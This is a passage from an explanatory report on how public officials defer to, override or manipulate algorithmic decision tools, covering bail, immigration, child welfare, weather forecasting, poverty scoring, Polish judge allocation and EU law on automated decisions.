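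If the same thing happened to a fraud investigator, a recommendation could lead to more findings of fraud, both true and false, without the change showing in the overall accuracy figure. But people took longer with the evidence-only display, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation, which may be too slow for an office with a long queue. People who knew more about the puzzles were just as prone to the shift, though knowing about word puzzles is very different from having professional experience.

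Professionals may be harder to influence, for better or worse. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose treatments to support the circulation in six written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They saw AI advice in various forms or none at all, and no form significantly changed the quality of their decisions. The cases were deliberately complex, so the experiment provides little evidence about routine ones.

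Advice in words can also hide the probability behind it. In the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from an image whether someone was over 21, with help from an AI that labelled one answer "more likely". That phrase could mean a 51% chance or a 95% chance, depending on the threshold the designer chose. The study suggests that people don't treat such advice as evidence whose strength they know. It doesn't yet show which wording works best, but replacing the phrase with a probability or an explicit recommendation is among the further experiments it proposes.

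The largest of the 2026 experiments, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), took place at a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The score predicted the applicant's chance of admission, based on past decisions. It came with no recommendation and no cut-off for automatic admission or rejection.

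The researchers had built two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Applicants whose officers saw the higher score were hardly more likely to get in, even when the two models disagreed substantially. The score was only one of the things officers had to consider, along with essays, reference letters and the university's priorities. Since the officers received no recommendations, the experiment can't show whether adding "admit" to the higher scores would have changed their decisions, the way Kentucky's advice did for judges who already knew the label.

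## Overriding the algorithm: how often officials do it and whether it helps

How often officials override an algorithm depends partly on how often they disagree with it and partly on how much trouble it is to say so.

### What it costs to disagree

Some agencies ask officials to give a reason for overriding the algorithm. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) describes how ICE officers and supervisors must type an explanation when they disagree with the agency's risk software. This requirement is a small burden if two words are enough, as they were for Kentucky's judges, and a larger one if an auditor may later criticise the answer.

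Some agencies require a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a mid-Atlantic city where pretrial officers pass an algorithm's bail recommendation on to a judge. In some situations the officers can change the recommendation first, usually to make it harsher, but a supervisor has to agree, and they generally leave it unchanged. The judges don't need approval, and they override the recommendation in 18% of cases. The two jobs differ in other ways, so the need for approval may explain only part of the gap.

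An agency can also make it harder to override an algorithm in one direction than in the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with one of the highest risk scores, but not to investigate a call with a low score. The NEWS2 score sheet limits nurses in a similar one-sided way.

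Officials who are short of time have more reason to accept an algorithm's recommendation when overriding it takes longer. An ICE officer who objects has to read the file and write something, so Koulish and Calvo expected heavy caseloads to reduce dissent, especially from low-risk ratings. Their results were mixed. In busier offices, the unexplained gap between dissent from low-risk and high-risk ratings was narrower under one version of the software and wider under a later one. A rushed officer might accept the software's recommendation to save typing, or might object on instinct without reading the file closely.

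Managers may also read a log of overrides. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asks forecasters to record when and why they change the standard automated forecast. Just and Foley (2020), in *Streamlining the graphical forecast process*, say the aim is to improve the automated forecast and the procedures for using it. A forecaster who keeps correcting the same fault therefore has some reason to hope the bureau will fix it. But the log would discourage overrides if managers treated each entry as a failure to follow procedure.

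Officials may also ration their overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the usual rule only a limited number of times. Suppose the caseworker has one override for two days. Each day there is a 50% chance that the rule already picks the right household. If it doesn't, an override would do 10 units of good on average. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth 5 units on average, so the caseworker should use it today only if it would do more than 5 units of good.

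Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness services in St. Louis. They had to infer the usual rule from past assignments and treated departures from it as overrides, so some of the "overrides" may have followed a rule that they missed. Caseworkers directed more of their overrides to a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

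### Why a low override rate can mislead

A low override rate can overstate how much officials defer to a tool. Suppose officials would match a tool's recommendations in 90% of cases without seeing them and in 95% after seeing them. They override only 5% of the recommendations they see, but the net rise in agreement is only 5 percentage points, because in most cases they would have made the same decision anyway.

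The same 5 points can also be described as a large effect, since the officials used to disagree in 10% of cases and the tool has halved that. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use a model that makes the difference clear. An official who would have decided otherwise follows the recommendation with some probability, so:

Agreement = share who would agree anyway + (share who would not × chance of giving way)

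In the example, officials would have agreed with 90% of recommendations without seeing them and give way on half of the other 10%, so agreement is 90% + (10% × 50%) = 95%. In Dane County, agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the judge gave way in about 19% of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed. Neither figure can be calculated from the override rate alone. The formula assumes that seeing a recommendation never leads officials to reject a decision they would otherwise have made.

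Officials can override an algorithm often and still be influenced by it. In Angelova and colleagues' study, judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. But the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so the recommendation still affected the judges' decisions.

To measure a tool's influence, an agency should calculate the recommendation in every case, show it in a random subset, and compare decisions made with and without it. Dane County's trial did this with a single judge, and Raji and Liu argue that showing the advice in only half the cases may distort the result. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore the advice because it is missing from half the cases, or may apply lessons from it to those cases. Either response would make the advice look less influential than it would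 be if the judge saw it every time. The judge's response may also depend on how many "high risk" labels or mistakes have come before.

A better design also randomises the officials, so that some judges see the recommendation in every case, some in half and some in none. This would show whether the recommendation's effect grows with exposure. The design needs many judges, and a small county may have only a few. If an agency can't randomise at all, researchers can look for a rule under which officials get advice in some cases but not in similar ones, as Albright did in Kentucky.

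### Dissent at ICE, 2012 to 2016

Koulish and Calvo had records of 1.4 million ICE cases, which the agency had processed with 19 successive versions of its risk software. The researchers use "dissent" for both officers' objections and supervisors' overrides. They looked most closely at two versions, one in use after the 2012 presidential election and one in use before the election of 2016:

| Version | Officers' dissent when the software rated security risk low | Officers' dissent when it rated the risk high |
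|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (from 2012) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 (May 2015 to October 2016) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers objected much more often to low ratings than to high ones, which suggests they mostly wanted to be tougher than the software. By 2016 they almost never objected to a high rating.

Dissent also changed while the software stayed the same. Under version 2.3, the overall rate among officers fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, perhaps because they were getting used to a new tool. Familiarity can't explain the rise under version 6.3, from about 4% to almost 14%, as the 2016 election approached.

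On Monday 26 September 2016, the union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump. Officers dissented from an average of 26% of low security ratings in the 44 days around the announcement, but from 43.5% on the Tuesday after it and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The rise was brief, and a change in the cases that arrived that week could account for some of it, but it is hard to explain such a large rise by the merits of the cases alone.

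Disagreement with the software's recommendations also led ICE to change the software. In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its field offices that it was giving more weight to criminal records, so that fewer people would get a low security rating. The stated aim was to reduce how often supervisors needed to override the recommendation. In February 2015, the agency replaced most of the factors in the flight-risk score, such as community ties, with measures tied to its enforcement priorities, such as how recently a person had entered the country. But it also made the security score more lenient by no longer counting minor traffic offences, such as driving without a licence.

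Headquarters had changed the software to match officers' decisions more closely even before it removed "release" from the recommendations in 2017, so the fall in dissent between 2012 and 2015 doesn't mean that officers had become more willing to follow the software. We can't tell from the records whether the overrides were right.

### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found a way to judge overrides by their results, in a study they circulated in 2022 and published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release, with or without regular check-ins, in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest.

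A judge who prefers to release 95% of defendants will override this algorithm often, even if the judge agrees with it about who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 of every 100 defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the 85 with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead. The judge's overrides helped if fewer of the people the judge released missed court or were arrested again than would have under the algorithm's choices.

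Some of those 85 low-scoring defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from the differences between judges. Defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so the judges see similar people, but some judges release many more of them than others. The researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if everyone went free. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at every release rate.

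By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When the researchers changed their assumptions, between 87% and 98% of judges still did worse.

The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This finding is less certain, because the share falls to 8% if the researchers count only releases without money bail. Many of the apparent mistakes may therefore have come from misjudging what defendants could pay. A judge might set an amount that a risky defendant turns out to be able to pay, or one that a safe defendant can't.

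### What the better judges seem to know

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the recorded facts in much the same way. For example, both groups were about 14 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole than someone with the same risk score who wasn't.

To find where the groups differed, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges' real decisions led to lower rates than their predicted ones, while the other judges' led to higher rates. So the better judges seem to have made good use of something outside the record. The data don't show what it was, but it could have been something like a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's ties to the community.

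The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants. Such cases had little effect on the better judges.

The better judges would be hard to identify from their CVs. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them, but experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. With only 62 judges, these estimates are imprecise. A judge's record in earlier cases did predict how well they did in later ones. A ban on overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. A court could instead tell judges how their own overrides had turned out, which might do more good than one rule for everybody.

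The judges saw the recommendation before they decided, so the study compares judges who have the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, and doesn't show how the judges would have done without it. The comparison also works only because the law in that city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. If an official has several legitimate aims, an override can be right even when it leads to a worse result on one of them.

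Pretrial algorithms predict imperfectly, which leaves plenty of room for officials to add information. *Man and Machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools whose predictive scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the Allegheny County hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home is 18 or more for any child, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor can still agree to dismiss it.

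For a time, a fault made certain database searches return zero, so the tool calculated some families' scores from incorrect information. Some scores were wrong as a result, though most were still at or near the right value. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using data up to December 2017.

Workers did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow the tool blindly, however:

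| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers were best at catching scores that were too low. They investigated cases that should have been labeled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

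Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that were mistakenly labeled mandatory, and below the highest scores there was little sign that they corrected overestimates. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed, but so may ordinary caution, since dismissing a call about a child in danger is a worse mistake than investigating unnecessarily, and the two effects can't be separated in this study.

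De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors because they could still listen to the caller and look up the family's history in the original records, which were correct. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have never worked without a score may not do as well.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who reads the file, forms a view and gives the score only modest weight will make fewer mistakes when the score is faulty, even without noticing the fault. This protection depends on giving officials the time and records to reach their own view, not on asking them to look out for errors.

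The Allegheny results are more encouraging than the bail results, but the two studies addressed different questions. The call workers had correct facts that the faulty tool lacked, whereas the bail judges were mostly trying to improve on a tool that was working properly.

### How US forecasters edit the computer's forecast

Weather forecasters routinely override a computer, and they can find out within days whether they were right. In the United States they start from the National Blend of Models, which combines forecasts from many weather models. For temperature and wind, the software corrects each model for its errors over the past two to four months and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. For visibility and the chance of rain, experts choose the weights because there is no reliable record of what happened at every point. Manikin and Rudack (2026) call those choices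 "very subjective" in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*.

The result fills a grid covering the country. Forecasters open the grid in an editing program, and the computer's forecast stands unless they change it. Suppose the blend predicts 31°F in a valley where cold air collects on clear nights. The forecaster can select the valley and lower the temperature there by four degrees. According to the National Weather Service, forecasters can also redraw contours or type in a value, for all or part of the grid.

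A forecaster's edit may not last, because the next run of the models can overwrite it. *Edit Retention for the "ForecastBuilder" Process* (Gibson and Leach, 2019) describes a tool that lets forecasters mark the grids they want to keep. Without it, they would have to repeat their corrections each time new data arrived.

### What the edits add

Forecasters' edits seem to add little on average. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka (2016), in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations*, report that the unedited blend was generally more accurate than forecasters' official forecasts. But they checked both against the same estimate of actual conditions that the blend uses to correct its errors, which gave the blend an advantage.

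Australia's Bureau of Meteorology avoided this problem by checking forecasts against readings from weather stations. Just and Foley report that the automated forecasts were mostly about as good as the official ones. In many cases they also changed less from one issue to the next.

Forecasters object that average accuracy hides how well forecasts do in extreme weather. A blend of many models can smooth out an extreme that only a few of them predict. Just and Foley reply that the blend will show a dangerous event if the models agree on it. That doesn't help when the models disagree, which may be when a forecaster's judgement is most useful. An average over hundreds of ordinary days can't settle this, so a better test would compare edited and unedited forecasts for storms, floods and heatwaves alone.

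The blend also has known faults that forecasters can watch for. In the first heatwave of the year, the software may still be correcting for the models' errors in cooler weather, which can push an already hot forecast too high. In one snowfall case under the old version, the main forecast at 777 of 8,309 sites was higher than the 99th percentile of the blend's own range of possible outcomes. Version 5.0, due to enter service in April 2026, removes that inconsistency.

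### Editing as AI models arrive

The National Weather Service (2015) told its staff that the blend was not "a way to remove the human completely from grid editing". By April 2026 they were still editing, but much less. The blend had become the official forecast for the contiguous United States for days four to seven, and a national centre made only minor edits in consultation with local offices. Local offices still edited the blend themselves for forecasts up to day three, though Manikin and Rudack write that the service would soon pursue a national process for those days too.

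Version 5.0 of the blend added two AI forecast models, one European and one American, to the conventional ones. Forecasters still edit a blend, but they may not be able to tell how much an AI model contributed to a particular number. The American and Australian comparisons date from before this change. If the new inputs make the blend more accurate, routine edits will improve it even less, but forecasters will also have to learn where the new version goes wrong.

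Both weather services want forecasters to spend the time they save on dangerous weather and on advising the people who have to respond to it. Some forecasters feel they are losing the part of the job they trained for. Just and Foley describe staff in both countries who felt "automated out of a job", although nobody had forbidden them to edit.

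## Choices made before the case arrives: data entry, thresholds and required fields

People can edit a computer's result after seeing it, as weather forecasters do, but they can also influence it beforehand by choosing what to type in, whom the calculation covers or which questions the screen asks. Researchers disagree about what automation does to discretion partly because they study different points in this process. Some study caseworkers and report that discretion has disappeared. Others study the system's designers and conclude, as Bovens and Zouridis did in 2002, that discretion has moved to them.

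In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) return to that argument with newer Dutch cases. In 2014 computers decided 77% of child benefit applications, and they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Fraud-risk rules select the remaining returns for officials to handle, so whoever wrote those rules decided which returns a human would read.

The power to make an exception for one person can disappear without anyone else acquiring it. A Dutch grant officer in the 1960s could decide that one student deserved more money, whereas a programmer can only decide that all students with the same recorded facts do. Saying that discretion "moves" to the designers is therefore slightly misleading.

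Zouridis and colleagues add that officials who still enter the facts can control the result through what they enter. This may not be discretion in the legal sense either, since entering false information to get the right answer breaks the rules.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombian officials did this on a very large scale. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, known by its Spanish abbreviation SISBEN. A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

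The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, so local officials had no say in the formula or the cut-off. But they decided when to hold the interviews, and they processed the answers.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Municipalities were free to choose when to hold interviews, and until 1997 the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. This timing was self-interested, because many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, so holding one could win a vote.

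Sometime after July 1997, municipal administrators received a presentation and a pamphlet explaining the formula. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped abruptly just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

Most officials who cheated seem to have relied on false answers rather than typing over the final score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, and the drop at 47 remained. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same person had entered their data.

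About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national household survey. About 91% of the suspicious interviews took place after 1997.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. They put the cost at around 7% of the health and social security budget.

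Colombia's 1999 recession would not explain a sudden drop at exactly 47, though it could have made more families poor. Scores calculated from a separate household survey in 2003 showed no such drop. The formula doesn't produce one either. It allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number of combinations that lead to each score changes smoothly around the cut-off.

### Why a known formula invites false answers

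Suppose a family's true score is 49 and it needs a score of 47 to qualify for health insurance. An official who knows the formula can see that recording a cheaper floor and one year less of school would lower the score enough. Without knowing the formula, the official might falsify several answers and still leave the score above 47. Lowering another family's score from 80 to 60 would not qualify that family for insurance.

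Camacho and Conover model a mayor who weighs extra votes against the risk of getting caught. In words, their result is:

Share of ineligible people whose scores the mayor lowers = (closeness of the election × voters' responsiveness × value of winning × benefit to each voter × share of people above the cut-off) ÷ cost of cheating

Explaining the formula to officials made cheating easier, so the model predicts more of it. It also predicts more cheating where elections are close, and the data are consistent with this. Where competition in the previous election was one standard deviation higher, the drop at the cut-off was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. The researchers found no such relationship in the other periods they tested. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later.

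Some of the families may have been in real need that the score failed to measure, and a false answer would have given them an exception that the rules didn't allow. Camacho and Conover leave this possibility open, but nobody could have judged 45,000 people's needs individually and recorded the same answers for all of them. Unlike someone who enters a false answer, an official who makes an exception openly has to give a reason, which a supervisor can check.

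For the second census, which began in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for the cut-off, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second census. Secrecy also prevents a family from checking why it was refused.

The fixed formula also made the fraud easier to detect. Two economists could recalculate millions of scores and identify the month and municipality of the suspicious ones. If caseworkers had decided each application on their own impressions, favouritism would have left much less evidence.

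### How Poland draws a judge

Judges differ, so anyone who can choose the judge has some influence over the outcome of a case. Navratil's *Practice of the case allocation system in Hungary* examined the rules in 11 Hungarian courts and found them flexible enough for politically sensitive cases to go to "reliable" judges. Assigning judges at random is supposed to prevent this.

Software doesn't guarantee a fair draw when courts allocate cases. Bulgaria was already using a computer program for this when a scandal broke out in 2014 over suspected manipulation at Sofia City Court. The country introduced a new, centralised system the following year.

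Poland's System of Random Allocation of Cases, known as SLPS, began operating in January 2018. The Ministry of Justice developed it and sets its rules. According to Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), the software normally chooses the judge who will lead a case as follows:

1. It lists the judges in the court division who can take that category of case.
2. It sorts them by their current load in the category, lightest first.
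3. It puts the first half of the list into a pool, up to a maximum of four judges.
4. It draws one judge from the pool with a random number.
5. It adds the cost of the case to that judge's load.

The cost depends on the judge as well as the case:

Cost = weight of the case × absence factor ÷ allocation rate

The absence factor is 252 ÷ (252 − working days absent), up to a maximum of 4. The allocation rate is the share of a normal caseload that a judge should receive. For a case with a weight of 1, a judge at the full rate with no absences gets a cost of 1. For a judge at half the full rate who has been away for 63 working days, the cost is 1.33 ÷ 0.5, or 2.66. The second judge's load rises faster, so they will be in the pool less often.

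The draw is therefore random only among the judges with the lightest loads. If 12 judges are available, the eight with the heaviest loads have no chance of getting the case. The ministry gives up some randomness to spread the work more evenly.

### What people can still set

IRCAI's *Random Allocation of Judges System*, which draws on material from the Council of Europe, describes the Polish system as removing "any possibility of human interference". The ministry's own document lists several settings that people control:

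| Setting | Effect on the draw |
|---|---|
| Allocation rate | A lower rate means fewer cases, and zero normally removes the judge |
| "Exclude from draw" switch | Removes the judge from all cases or from one category |
| Exclusion from a single case | Removes the judge from that draw |
| Paused intake | Stops new cases in a category for a period |
| One-off load | Changes how much work the system counts for the judge |
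| "Docket building" | Can give a judge three of the four places in the pool |

There are good reasons for all of these. A judge may be ill or related to one of the parties, and a newly appointed judge needs cases. But whoever controls the settings can also determine the result. If they leave only one judge available, the software will pick that judge and still record the choice as random.

Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) mentions media reports that the system drew the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person. That can happen by chance. If a person had three cases and the same four judges were in the pool each time, one judge would get all three about once in 16 times. To tell luck from manipulation, an auditor would need to know who was in each pool and who had changed the settings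 before the draw.

DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* quotes Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found that missing functions and other shortcomings had kept the project from allocating cases randomly and evenly by the end of the audit.

### Secrecy, disclosure and the 2026 ruling

The foundation spent four years in litigation to obtain the algorithm. The watchdog group Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that a Polish court had refused disclosure partly because outsiders might use the information to interfere with the draw. Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* reports that a higher court ruled in July 2021 that the minister had to provide access.

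The first court feared something like what happened in Colombia, where officials could exploit the formula because they also controlled the answers that went into it. But parties to a Polish lawsuit don't control judges' loads or exclusions. People working inside the courts do, and secrecy didn't restrain them.

The ministry now publishes long descriptions of the algorithm, but not the source code, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*. Outsiders can therefore examine the rules but can't check that the program follows them.

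In that case, a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a panel that included a judge drawn by SLPS was a lawful tribunal. The court's governing college had released another judge from the cases, and the software then drew a replacement. In a March 2026 opinion, Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the Court, said that EU law doesn't allow a college to withdraw cases from a judge without stated criteria or reasons, even if the judge agrees. But he accepted random allocation by software if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference.

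On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a panel formed in this way counts as an independent and impartial tribunal where the first judge had asked to be released. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court also said the system should follow transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use.

Meanwhile, Poland had returned some of the choice of judges to people. An ordinance of 30 September 2025 lets the heads of courts select two of the three judges on a panel, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025). The change described is narrower than the headline suggests, covering only those two seats. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said it would make the courts more effective. Because the ministry chooses the heads of courts, the change also gives people close to the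 executive more influence over who hears a case. They will use that influence openly, though, whereas someone who excludes judges before a draw can attribute the result to chance.

### The required path through eCAT

A program can also restrict how officials reach a decision without calculating anything. In the United States, state examiners make the first decision on claims for Social Security disability benefits. They must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five questions that federal regulations set:

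1. Is the person doing substantial paid work?
2. Do they have a severe medical condition?
3. Does it match or equal one on the agency's list of disabling conditions?
4. Can they still do their previous work?
5. Can they do any other work?

Some steps can settle the claim. For example, a person whose condition is on the list qualifies at step three. The regulations required this order before eCAT existed, but an examiner with a blank form could write the conclusion first and the reasoning later.

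*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT controls the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. Examiners fill in required fields, and the program then produces a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation. If the applicant appeals, this explanation is a key part of the record that judges read.

A required field can improve a decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about what they enter. An examiner who has to state why they gave little weight to a doctor's report may reread the report and change their mind, or may type a stock phrase to get to the next screen. An examiner may also have a good reason that doesn't fit any field, in which case a judge may never see it.

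The Social Security Administration (SSA) removed one option in version 9.0. At step five, the agency applies a set of rules that combine a person's physical capacity with their age, education and work experience. If the person's circumstances match a rule, the rule "directs" the decision, meaning it settles the claim. Otherwise the examiner can use it only as a guide. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy physical work, and generally supports finding them not disabled.

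Rule 204.00 would be a poor basis for deciding a claim from someone with severe depression who can lift heavy boxes but can't concentrate for an hour. According to Talbert, SSA changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use the rule to direct a decision. The agency announced the change in an administrative message and did not change the regulation.

Talbert treats the change as policymaking through software and argues that such designs can amount to legal rules. But if examiners were applying the rule by mistake, the software prevented an error rather than a lawful choice. It also removed a way to reach a refusal, whereas ICE's removal of "release" made a favourable decision harder. If SSA had blocked the wrong rule, though, every examiner in the country would have faced the same obstacle at once, and none could have corrected it by reading the regulation more carefully.

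### Did eCAT make decisions more consistent?

The evidence is old and thin. *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) examined 500 claims decided by "single decision makers", examiners who could decide many claims without a doctor's signature, and 500 decided on appeal. Single decision makers had been granting a larger share of claims than the national average. Those who used the tool, known as eCAT, were closer to that average, and appeals moved faster if the first examiner had used it.

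An allowance rate closer to the average may mean that examiners applied the rules more uniformly. It doesn't show that they decided correctly, because the more generous examiners may have been right about their applicants. The inspector general called the results an early snapshot of 2010, when most of these offices had used eCAT for less than a year. Offices that adopted the tool early may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

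An earlier review by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found eCAT useful for documenting the analysis of claims. This benefit is easier to establish than improved consistency, and it may be the tool's main one. A reviewer who disagrees with a decision can see at which of the five steps the examiner went wrong.

A better test would give the same files to examiners with and without eCAT and compare how often the examiners within each group agreed. The reviewers would also need an independent judgement of the right answer, since a tool can make everyone agree on the wrong one.

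### Studies that find discretion intact or improved

Some researchers report that officials keep their discretion after automation, or even use it better. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) studies Trelleborg, the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, and concludes that digitalisation improved officials' discretionary practices, mainly in ethical, democratic and professional terms.

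This doesn't necessarily mean the officials had more freedom. The researchers looked for effects such as fairer decisions, greater accountability and faster work, all of which a system could achieve by giving caseworkers fewer choices. They interviewed two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers in Trelleborg, but no applicants. The managers and politicians had reasons to speak well of a model that other municipalities were copying.

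Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen also cite research on a Norwegian court, where the complexity of the cases and the advocacy skills of the people involved kept technology from unduly influencing discretion. Zouridis and colleagues, however, describe Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded in 2007 that officials in automated agencies still interpreted rules and made choices, but that the technology concealed this. Managers who had once talked to the staff now saw reports and work instructions instead. Such an agency may wrongly believe it has eliminated discretion that it no longer supervises.

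In the most recent comparison across fields, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina (2026) sorted 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 by whether automation curtailed officials' discretion, supported it or left it in place. They found the greatest loss in labour market services, where decisions were already highly standardised. Welfare offices, general administration and courts kept more human involvement, and police officers kept the most discretion because they have to judge situations on the spot.

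The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for some fields is very limited. Thirteen of the 21 studies concern welfare and public health, while only one concerns policing and one the courts. Nearly half the studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands, and the search covered only open-access, English-language articles in one database.

The review's focus on officials' work also limits what it can show about where discretion goes. Police officers may feel as free as ever on patrol while the data analysts described by Zouridis and colleagues decide which streets they patrol. Similarly, a study of Polish judges could find that they decide cases as before but miss a change to the allocation settings that determine which cases they get.

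## What the law counts as a human decision

Suppose an official at a benefits office opens an application for housing support. The screen shows a red "likely ineligible" label, with "Refuse" selected by default. The official presses "Confirm" after 20 seconds. Countries differ on whether the official's confirmation makes the refusal a human decision, and on the legal consequences if it doesn't.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

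In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing support would. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments mainly need the last exception, which can allow a tax office to assess millions of returns by computer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of permitted cases, on the same three grounds.

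The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, since an agency can have someone press a button at the end. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people for banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

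Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score if the bank alone had made a decision. The law firm Bristows' commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

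The case involved private companies, but the same reasoning could apply to a public body. If the housing officials refuse nearly everyone with a red label, the label may count as the decision, and the office would need a law that authorises it. Changing the default on the screen would matter legally only if it changed how much officials relied on the label.

A high refusal rate is weak evidence that officials relied on the label, though, because they might have refused most of the same applicants without it. To find out whether they would have, the office would need a trial like Dane County's.

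### What Article 14 of the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act specifies what the software must let an overseer see and do. Its "high-risk" category includes many systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, assess asylum claims or help courts. The Act does not cover printed score sheets or, in general, simple programs that only carry out rules people have written.

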